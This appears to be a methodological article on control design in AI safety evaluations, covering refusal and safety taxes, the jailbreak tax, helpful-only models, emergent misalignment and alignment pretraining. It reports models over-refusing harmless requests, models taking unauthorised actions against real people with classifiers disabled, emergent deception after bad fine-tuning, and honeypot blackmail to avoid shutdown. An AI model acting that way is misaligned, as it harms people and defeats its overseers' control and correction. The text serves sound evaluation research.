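The amount that refusal training adds also depends on what the model learned beforehand. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford gave the same refusal training to 1.8-billion-parameter chat models that had been trained on differently filtered medical text. The refusal training data paired common health questions with one-sentence refusals, and ordinary instructions with normal answers. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions and instructions.

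| Treatment of medical text in pretraining | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reference | Reference |
| A placeholder replaced each medical token | About twice the reference rate | No notable increase |
| The model could read medical tokens but had no training in predicting them | Slightly below the reference rate | No notable increase |
| Whole medical documents removed | Only slightly more often than ordinary instructions | Nearly as often as health questions |

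Rathi and Radford suggest that recognising medical questions was easier for the model with the placeholders, even though it knew little medicine, because it only had to distinguish words it had learned to use from words it hadn't. This would also explain their finding that models trained on filtered data were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, though almost as good at separating medical text from other text. A developer who wanted refusals on one of those subjects and answers on the other would probably have more difficulty with a filtered model.

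The doubled refusal rate doesn't mean the training was especially effective. No model can refuse more than 100 percent of questions, so the unfiltered model refused at most about half of the health questions. Some models may also have declined health questions before the refusal training because they lacked the knowledge to answer. An evaluator can account for this by measuring each model's refusal rate before and after the training and comparing the increases.

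The model trained without medical documents shows why the test needs harmless requests. It had learned to refuse but had learned little about which requests to refuse. An evaluator who asked it only health questions would have missed this problem.

### What refusal training costs in ability

Researchers call a loss of general ability from safety training a "safety tax" or "alignment tax". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a sacrifice that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause, which builds the conclusion into the definition. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) has a definition that allows for a tax of zero:

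change in reasoning = score after safety training − score before safety training

If the change is negative, its size is the tax. The "before" model is the original model, meaning the same reasoning model just before safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* calls it the "base" model, but it is not a base model in the usual sense because it has already learned to reason through problems at length.

Other studies use different comparisons.

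| Study | Comparison model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Tax* (2025) | The same reasoning model before safety training | Lower scores on three reasoning benchmarks |
| *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) | Models trained on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples | Reasoning scores stayed stable |
| *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* | A model with the same two kinds of refusal training in the opposite order | One order greatly reduced general ability, and the other preserved it |

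*Safety Tax* trains a model first to reason and then to be safe. The reasoning training made the model less safe, and the safety training reversed this but lowered its reasoning scores. The model between the two stages is the right reference for measuring that loss. Comparing with the model from before both stages could hide the drop behind the gains from reasoning training. The choice of reference also affects the measured safety improvement, because part of that improvement only repairs damage from the reasoning stage.

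The size of the tax also depended on the safety data. Training on direct refusals made the model safer than training on SafeChain, a dataset whose answers include reasoning about safety, but reduced reasoning accuracy more. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites other work in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from how the safety examples are written rather than from learning to refuse.

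The stable scores in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* are good evidence that going from 100 to 2,000 safety examples does little harm to performance. They can't rule out a loss caused by the first 100 examples, because detecting it requires a comparison with the model trained on none. In the same experiments, about 1,000 examples were enough for strong safety results, so a developer may gain little by adding more.

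*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* shows that the order of training can change an evaluation's result. Models that learned to refuse harmful requests first and to admit ignorance second refused harmful requests reliably, but lost much of their general ability and factual accuracy. Models trained in the reverse order learned both kinds of refusal and kept their abilities. An evaluator who tried only one order could have reported that safety training caused a large loss or almost none, depending on the order.

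Some measurements of the alignment tax cover much more than refusal training. The survey describes work by Lin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. This training also teaches tone, format and general helpfulness, so comparing models before and after it can't show how much of the loss came from safety training. Even when the added data is only about safety, the evaluator needs a matched control to rule out the effect of extra training.

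Refusals can also lower a score on an ability test without a loss of ability. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 harmless mathematics questions correctly before safety training and 74 afterwards, but now declines 8. It attempted 92 questions and got about 80 percent of them right. Its mathematics is probably as good as before, and the developer needs to fix the unnecessary refusals. One remedy is to include harmless requests in the safety training, which reduced over-refusal in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* with as few as 100 examples.

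### How capable the model is when it doesn't refuse

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The answers can be worse than those the model would have given without refusal training, and Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much worse. They call the loss the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy of the original model − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy of the original model

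Instructions for building a weapon are hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They used either standing instructions or fine-tuning. With either method, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model refused more than 95 percent of the mathematics questions. The original model, which was the same Llama model before this treatment, may have had ordinary safety training, but it had not learned to refuse mathematics or biology.

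They then tried eight published jailbreaks. The original 70-billion-parameter model got 93.9 percent of the mathematics questions right. The most damaging jailbreak had a tax of 91 percent, so the model got only about 8 percent right when it answered. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. How often a jailbreak worked had no clear relationship to how much it reduced accuracy, and the tax was similarly high for models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

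When Nikolić and colleagues directly reversed the refusal treatment, accuracy returned to about its original level, so the treatment had not destroyed the ability. Performance on unrelated subjects also changed little. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.6 percent on social science and humanities questions before it was fine-tuned to refuse mathematics and 84.6 percent afterward. Models that refused biology scored between 87.0 and 91.2 percent on easy competition mathematics, compared with 88.5 percent for the original. The highest score came from a model that was only instructed to avoid biology. Such an instruction is unlikely to make a model better at mathematics, so gaps of this size are probably noise.

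An evaluator who has only the released model and one jailbreak could therefore badly underestimate what the model can do. Under the most damaging attack, the Llama model would have seemed unable to solve school mathematics problems. On a dangerous subject, the same mistake could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards.

The jailbreak tax may have two causes, because the original model answers the plain question while the refusal-trained model answers a version altered by the attack. If the alteration makes the question harder to understand, any model will do worse. Nikolić and colleagues note that earlier researchers found lower scores on the general test MMLU when they applied jailbreaks to its questions. An evaluator can separate the causes by also giving the attacked questions to the original model. Any drop in the original model's score comes from the altered question,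 and any further drop in the refusal-trained model's score comes from the way its training interacts with the attack.

Nikolić and colleagues used a related control for Claude 3.5 Haiku because they didn't have its original version. They reworded mathematics problems to mention harmful things, which made the model refuse most of them, and used versions about unicorns and magic potions as the reference. Jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26 percent compared with the harmless versions. To exclude problems spoiled by the rewording, they kept only those whose harmless version the model had solved. Some of those solutions may have been lucky, so an evaluator who selects questions this way should ask them again before calculating the reference score.

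The formula can also score the two models on different questions. It uses the original model's accuracy on all the questions, but the attacked model's accuracy only on those it answered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model scores 80 percent overall and 95 percent on the questions where the jailbreak works. If the attacked model gets 76 percent of those right, the published formula gives a tax of (80 − 76) / 80, or 5 percent. Comparing the two models on the same questions gives (95 − 76) / 95, or 20 percent. The mismatch matters most when a jailbreak rarely works, and one of the attacks on the biology questions succeeded less than 20 percent of the time.

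### Helpful-only models and disabled safeguards in practice

Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to let researchers use versions of their models without safety training. Anthropic already uses such versions in its own tests. For Mythos 5, it gave a helpful-only version to the experts who probed the model for help with biological and chemical weapons, and used the same version for automated tests about known biological weapons. It used the final model for automated tests on designing biological sequences, because refusals weren't a problem there.

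As with Mythos 5.1, the helpful-only version came from an earlier snapshot. Anthropic expected its dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to the final model's, but did not compare the two directly. A developer could check this with difficult biology tasks that neither version refuses. If both score equally well, the helpful-only scores are probably a good guide to the final model's knowledge.

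Some tests can't measure the final model's capability because it refuses to do them. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media, and the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version scored 29.5 out of 32 on a campaign to discourage voting and 28.5 on one to inflame social divisions, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for the helpful-only version of Mythos 5. Comparing these two versions gives a much better idea of how capability changed than comparing two refusals would have. But the new scores are close to the maximum and the targets were simulated users, so Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive about whether the model had reached the company's higher threshold for harmful manipulation.

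The same system card shows why readers have to check which version each test used. It describes the helpful-only model as having no safeguards in one place and "reduced harmlessness training" in another, so some refusal training may remain. It also describes Mythos 5.1 itself as having no safeguards, but the model still refused most of the harmful computer tasks, so "safeguards" there evidently means the additional protections around the model. The risk section begins by stating that all its evaluations used the final model, but several of the biology scores came from the earlier helpful-only version.

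Outside testers sometimes remove only the protections around a model. The UK AI Security Institute turned off the cyber classifiers, which are separate systems that detect and block misuse, and ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Turning off the classifiers does not produce a helpful-only model, because it leaves the model's weights and any refusal training unchanged.

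In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objects that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". The objection is fair if the results are used to estimate what customers will experience, but weaker if they are used to learn what the model might do when its outer protections fail.

To measure how much the classifiers help, the institute would need to run the same challenge with them on. Incidents occurred in about 8 percent of runs, so even if the classifiers halved that rate, the institute would need more than 500 runs in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

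## Separate what the training taught from the fact of more training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that three chat models gave substantially more harmful answers after fine-tuning on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions and responses. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar loss of safety after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though harmful data did more damage. So if a model becomes less safe after training on some dataset, comparing it with the original model can't show whether the dataset's content was responsible, because many other datasets might have had the same effect.

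Updating the weights seems to do little damage by itself. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on human-written answers with models fine-tuned on their own answers to the same questions. The models trained on their own answers were much less harmful. When trained on the Dolly questions, they were slightly safer than the original at first, and only slightly less safe after more training. Most of the damage therefore came from content that was harmless but new to the model.

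The choice of test can also determine whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less harmful. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on GSM8K was much less harmful than the original on one safety benchmark and more harmful on another.

A matched control helps separate the effect of the ingredient under test from the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. It starts from the same checkpoint as the treated model and trains on the same number of examples, of the same length and format, for the same number of steps at the same learning rate. Only the ingredient under test differs. The evaluator then asks both models the same questions and scores them in the same way. The difference between their scores estimates the effect of the ingredient, and comparing each model with the original shows how much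 it has changed.

### The controls for emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls in that study. The "secure" control was trained on secure code. The "educational" control was trained on the same insecure code as the treated model, but in its training examples the user requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control became broadly misaligned. The treated model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions and 6 percent of the time on a set of 48.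 According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the study's researchers picked the eight questions after seeing the results and preregistered the 48.

The secure control shows that fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the effect. The educational control shows that the insecure code isn't enough either, at least on the questions in the study. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns from what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. Someone who supplies flawed code on request may mean well, but someone who slips it in unannounced probably doesn't.

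Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, extended this approach to eight models and 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, the control used the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. The researchers measured how often each model misbehaved before and after training, and expressed the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

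A rise from 70 to 80 percent is therefore a shift of 0.33, because it uses up a third of the remaining 30 points. These are some of the average shifts:

| Behaviour | Trained on bad answers | Matched control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| Average of all eight behaviours | 0.233 | −0.023 | 0.257 |

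Comparing models only before and after training would slightly overstate the effect on hallucination and understate the effect on deception by about a fifth. But the controls aren't neutral, because training on good answers may make a model more honest. The figure of 0.543 is therefore the difference between training on bad answers and training on good ones. A control trained on the model's own earlier answers would better isolate the effect of the bad answers.

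Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, the control for insecure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Domingues and colleagues report that the insecure-code dataset was also the only one whose control used different prompts. But Dubiński and colleagues describe the secure and insecure prompts as identical, so anyone who reuses these datasets should compare the files first. If the prompts differ, they could account for some of the effect attributed to insecure code.

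Matching the number of examples doesn't guarantee the same number of training steps. Domingues and colleagues filled each step with about 16,000 tokens, so a control with answers twice as long would take more steps to cover the same number of examples. Length and other surface features can also strongly affect results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out a surface difference in the data without changing the data's meaning, the same models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

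Training on harmless but unusual data is another useful control. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes in art and music. Of the model's 918 coherent answers to the eight questions, 54 were misaligned, or 5.9 percent. A copy trained on 200 harmless answers about excrement gave 47 misaligned answers out of 1,039, or 4.5 percent. Another research group had reported 4.0 percent for a model trained on insecure code.

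These rates are too close to rank, especially since they depend on the judge. When Gupta and colleagues had a different language model score the same answers from the model trained on the first dataset, the rate changed from 3.7 to 8.0 percent under one scoring rule. Still, an evaluator who finds a rate of 5 percent after training on bad data shouldn't assume that the bad data caused it. The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the result either, because the first model trained on 25 times as many examples as the second and had a similar rate. A further control, trained on the same questions about art and music but with popular tastes as the answers, would show whether the oddness of the answers mattered.

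### Match the data, the compute or the skill

Two models can train on the same number of examples but differ in how much compute they used and how well they learned the task. The evaluator has to choose whether to match the number of examples, the compute or the task performance, and the choice can change the verdict. Suppose a developer compares a model trained on insecure code with a control trained on secure code. The secure examples are twice as long, and the control needs more of them before its programs work as often as the other model's.

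| What the evaluator matches | Insecure examples | Secure examples | Harmful answers (insecure, secure) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: same number of examples | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12%, 5% | +7 points |
| Compute: same number of tokens | 6,000 | 3,000 | 12%, 3% | +9 points |
| Skill: same share of working programs | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2%, 4% | −2 points |

Matching the data is useful for a customer choosing between the two datasets, while matching compute is better for a developer with a fixed training budget. Matching skill shows whether a model can learn to write working programs from insecure examples without becoming more harmful than one trained on secure examples.

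Schreiber and Goldstein found a gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned. They define emergent misalignment as the difference between models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code, because training on secure code also made some models slightly worse. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but it appeared with both random seeds in only two of 12 open models. They saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

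In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe checkpoint was step 8 of 40, when the model had already acquired 93 percent of its skill at writing insecure code. By the end of training, it scored about 3 points worse than the secure model on a ten-point alignment scale. This model can therefore learn nearly all of the skill before it becomes misaligned. An evaluator who compared the two models only after equal amounts of training would miss this and conclude that learning to write insecure code makes the model misaligned. Across the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the last safe checkpoint had 93 percent of the skill on average, with a range from 75 to 100 percent.

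"Safe" here means that the test found no statistically significant difference, so there could still be a small effect. The pattern also didn't hold for reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned on that data, on average after learning only 39 percent of the task. But the alignment questions cover harm and safety, so bad medical advice is much closer to what they measure than bad code is.

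The treated model and the control also have to be trained at the same learning rate. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3 percent of the default learning rate, it kept 97.7 percent of its performance on the task, but its gap from the secure model fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. If an evaluator had used the low rate for the treated model and the default for the control, much of the effect would have disappeared for reasons unrelated to the data.

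Identical settings can give different models very different amounts of effective training. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of only 0.001. They suspect that its architecture prevented LoRA, the fine-tuning method they used, from reaching much of the network. An evaluator should check how well each model learned the training task before concluding that one resists misalignment.

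### Use four models to test whether a safeguard lasts

To learn whether a safeguard survives later fine-tuning, an evaluator needs four models: one with the safeguard and one without it, each before and after the same fine-tuning. Suppose they comply with harmful requests at these invented rates:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
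| With the safeguard | 10% | 45% | +35 points |
| Protection from the safeguard | 50 points | 25 points | −25 points |

A developer who tested only the model with the safeguard would see compliance rise by 35 points and might blame the whole rise on the safeguard failing. But fine-tuning adds 10 points even without a safeguard to undo. The loss of protection is the difference between the two changes:

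(45 − 10) − (70 − 60) = 25 points

Half of the original 50 points of protection remains. If fine-tuning had raised both rates by 10 points, the models would have become more harmful, but the safeguard would have been as effective as before.

This calculation needs more data than a simple comparison because it combines the errors of four measurements. If those errors are independent and each rate has a standard error of s, the result has a standard error of 2s. With 500 prompts per model, s can be as high as 2.2 points, so the result's standard error can be up to about 4.5 points. Differences between training runs add further error.

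The models fine-tuned on Dolly show why all four measurements matter. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* also tested versions with some of their weights pruned to make them less harmful. After fine-tuning, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.300 and the pruned one 0.036, which is 88 percent lower. This comparison shows how much safer the pruned model is after fine-tuning, but not how much of its protection fine-tuning removed. Measuring that also requires the scores from before fine-tuning. The paper reports that harmfulness rose significantly less in the pruned models than in the ordinary ones.

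The same design can test whether misbehaviour depends on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues used it to re-examine the educational control, which had seemed harmless in the original study. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with seven random seeds for each dataset and tested the models on the usual questions with and without a note that the user was preparing materials for a class.

| Training data | Standard prompt | Teaching prompt |
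|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Near zero | Near zero |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The educational model was misaligned after all, but only when the prompt resembled its training data. The secure control shows that the teaching prompt alone does not make a fine-tuned model misbehave. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar result with the prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", which had no such effect on the model before fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues found only 0.3 percent misalignment with their teaching prompt in GPT-4o, the model in the original study, so the earlier conclusion still roughly holds for that model.

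The educational and secure models differ in both the code and the request. A model trained on secure code that users had requested for teaching would separate their effects. If it also misbehaved when given the teaching prompt, the wording of the requests would be enough to cause the misbehavior. If it didn't, the insecure code would have to be part of the cause.

Diluting bad data with good data can also leave misalignment that standard questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time with the standard prompt, but 25 percent of the time when a system prompt asked it to format its answers like code. A developer testing such a remedy should therefore test both the treated model and its controls with prompts that resemble the bad data.

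### Teaching Claude Why

When a safety intervention consists of additional training, the control needs additional training too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one honeypot, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

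Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of test scenarios designed to tempt it. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant always behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15 percent. They then generated new answers with instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. Training on the best version of this data reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

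The comparison between 15 and 3 percent is more informative than the fall from 22 percent, because both models were trained on good behaviour in the same kind of scenario. Some of the results held up when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain those results. But answers that discuss ethics are probably longer. A control with equally long answers about something else, such as the technical details of the task, would show whether the ethical reasoning or the extra text made the difference.

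A different dataset, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked about as well with only 3 million tokens. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. The model trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved about 1 percent of the time, while the model trained on the unrewritten answers still misbehaved 19 percent of the time. The unrewritten answers are a good matched control because they came from the same procedure up to the rewriting step. So training on advice about dilemmas accounts for at most a few points of the improvement, and the quality of the answers accounts for nearly all of it.

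Kutasov and colleagues' other comparisons leave more room for alternative explanations.

| Treated model | Comparison model | Amount of text matched? | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, then on ordinary chats | Ordinary chats only | No | Equally many stories without AI characters |
| Trained on documents about the constitution and positive stories | Training without them | No | Equally many documents on an unrelated subject |
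| Safety training with tool descriptions and more varied system prompts | The same user requests in simpler settings | User requests only | One model with only the tools added, and another with only the new system prompts |

In the largest of the experiments with documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Training on the same number of unrelated documents might also change the rate, perhaps by weakening habits from earlier training. If the rate stayed near 65 percent after that training, the content of the constitution documents and stories would be a much more convincing explanation for the drop. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what the stories need to contain, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

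They also tested whether the improvement survives reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers. They started from four versions of a smaller Claude model:

- One trained only on generic chats and tasks.
- One trained on the constitution documents, then on the same generic data.
- One trained on the constitution documents, then on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour.
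- One trained on the constitution documents, then on questions about the model's values.

The versions with generic data were measured before and after reinforcement learning, so they form a complete two-by-two test of the documents. Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefit persisted and that the documents and reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects. No version had the high-quality examples without the documents, so the experiment can't show whether those examples would have worked as well alone.

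### Pretraining text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves worse because it has read about AIs behaving badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Each test question described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety, using textbooks for some and articles and similar sources for others.

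| Model | Main pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 500 billion tokens | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered to remove most discussion of AI | 500 billion tokens, with some text repeated | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 500 billion tokens plus 5 billion synthetic ones | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 500 billion tokens plus 5 billion synthetic ones | 9% | 6% |

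A shorter second stage of 50 billion tokens treated the text in the same way. The filtered and unfiltered models trained on equally many tokens, but the models with synthetic text trained on about 1 percent more, which is unlikely to explain a fall from 45 to 9 percent. The models with good and bad behaviour added are also nearly matched controls for each other. Their synthetic documents came in equal amounts and described similar situations, but the AI in them chose opposite actions. The 42-point gap between these models on article questions is strong evidence that the described behaviour matters.

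Neither model shows the effect of neutral synthetic text. A control trained on 5 billion tokens about people facing similar choices would help. If it also made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, some of the benefit would come from training on text about careful decisions, whether or not an AI makes them.

The filtered model needs a different control. The filter removed 9.3 percent of the main pretraining text, including general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines. Training another model with the same amount of other technology writing removed instead would show whether it mattered that the missing text was about AI. Removing only the negative portrayals of AI would test the researchers' hypothesis more directly.

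The textbook questions are the fairer test of the synthetic text because Tice and colleagues generated no documents for them. They had generated thousands for each article question, so a model could do well on those by repeating the choices it had read about. On the textbook questions, the text about good behaviour still had a large effect, while the text about bad behaviour had no effect.

All four models then went through the same instruction and safety training. Afterwards, the unfiltered model made misaligned choices on 34 percent of article questions, compared with 9 percent for the model with good behaviour added. Both were prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The gap was 36 points before this training and 25 points after, so roughly 70 percent of the advantage remained. The comparison is approximate because the earlier tests did not use that prompt.

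The model trained with added text about bad behaviour started out more misaligned than the unfiltered one but ended up less misaligned after later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on such text may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. An evaluator who tested only the base models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the chat models people would use. The later training mixed about 150,000 safety examples into more than 2 million conversations. Repeating it with ordinary conversations in place of the safety examples would show whether the safety examples caused the reversal or whether any chat training would have.

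Each full pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which makes extra controls expensive. But Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the text about good behaviour only in the final tenth of training. A researcher could therefore take two copies of the unfiltered checkpoint at that point and finish training one with added neutral synthetic text and the other with added text about good behaviour. Each copy would need roughly a tenth of the compute of a full run.
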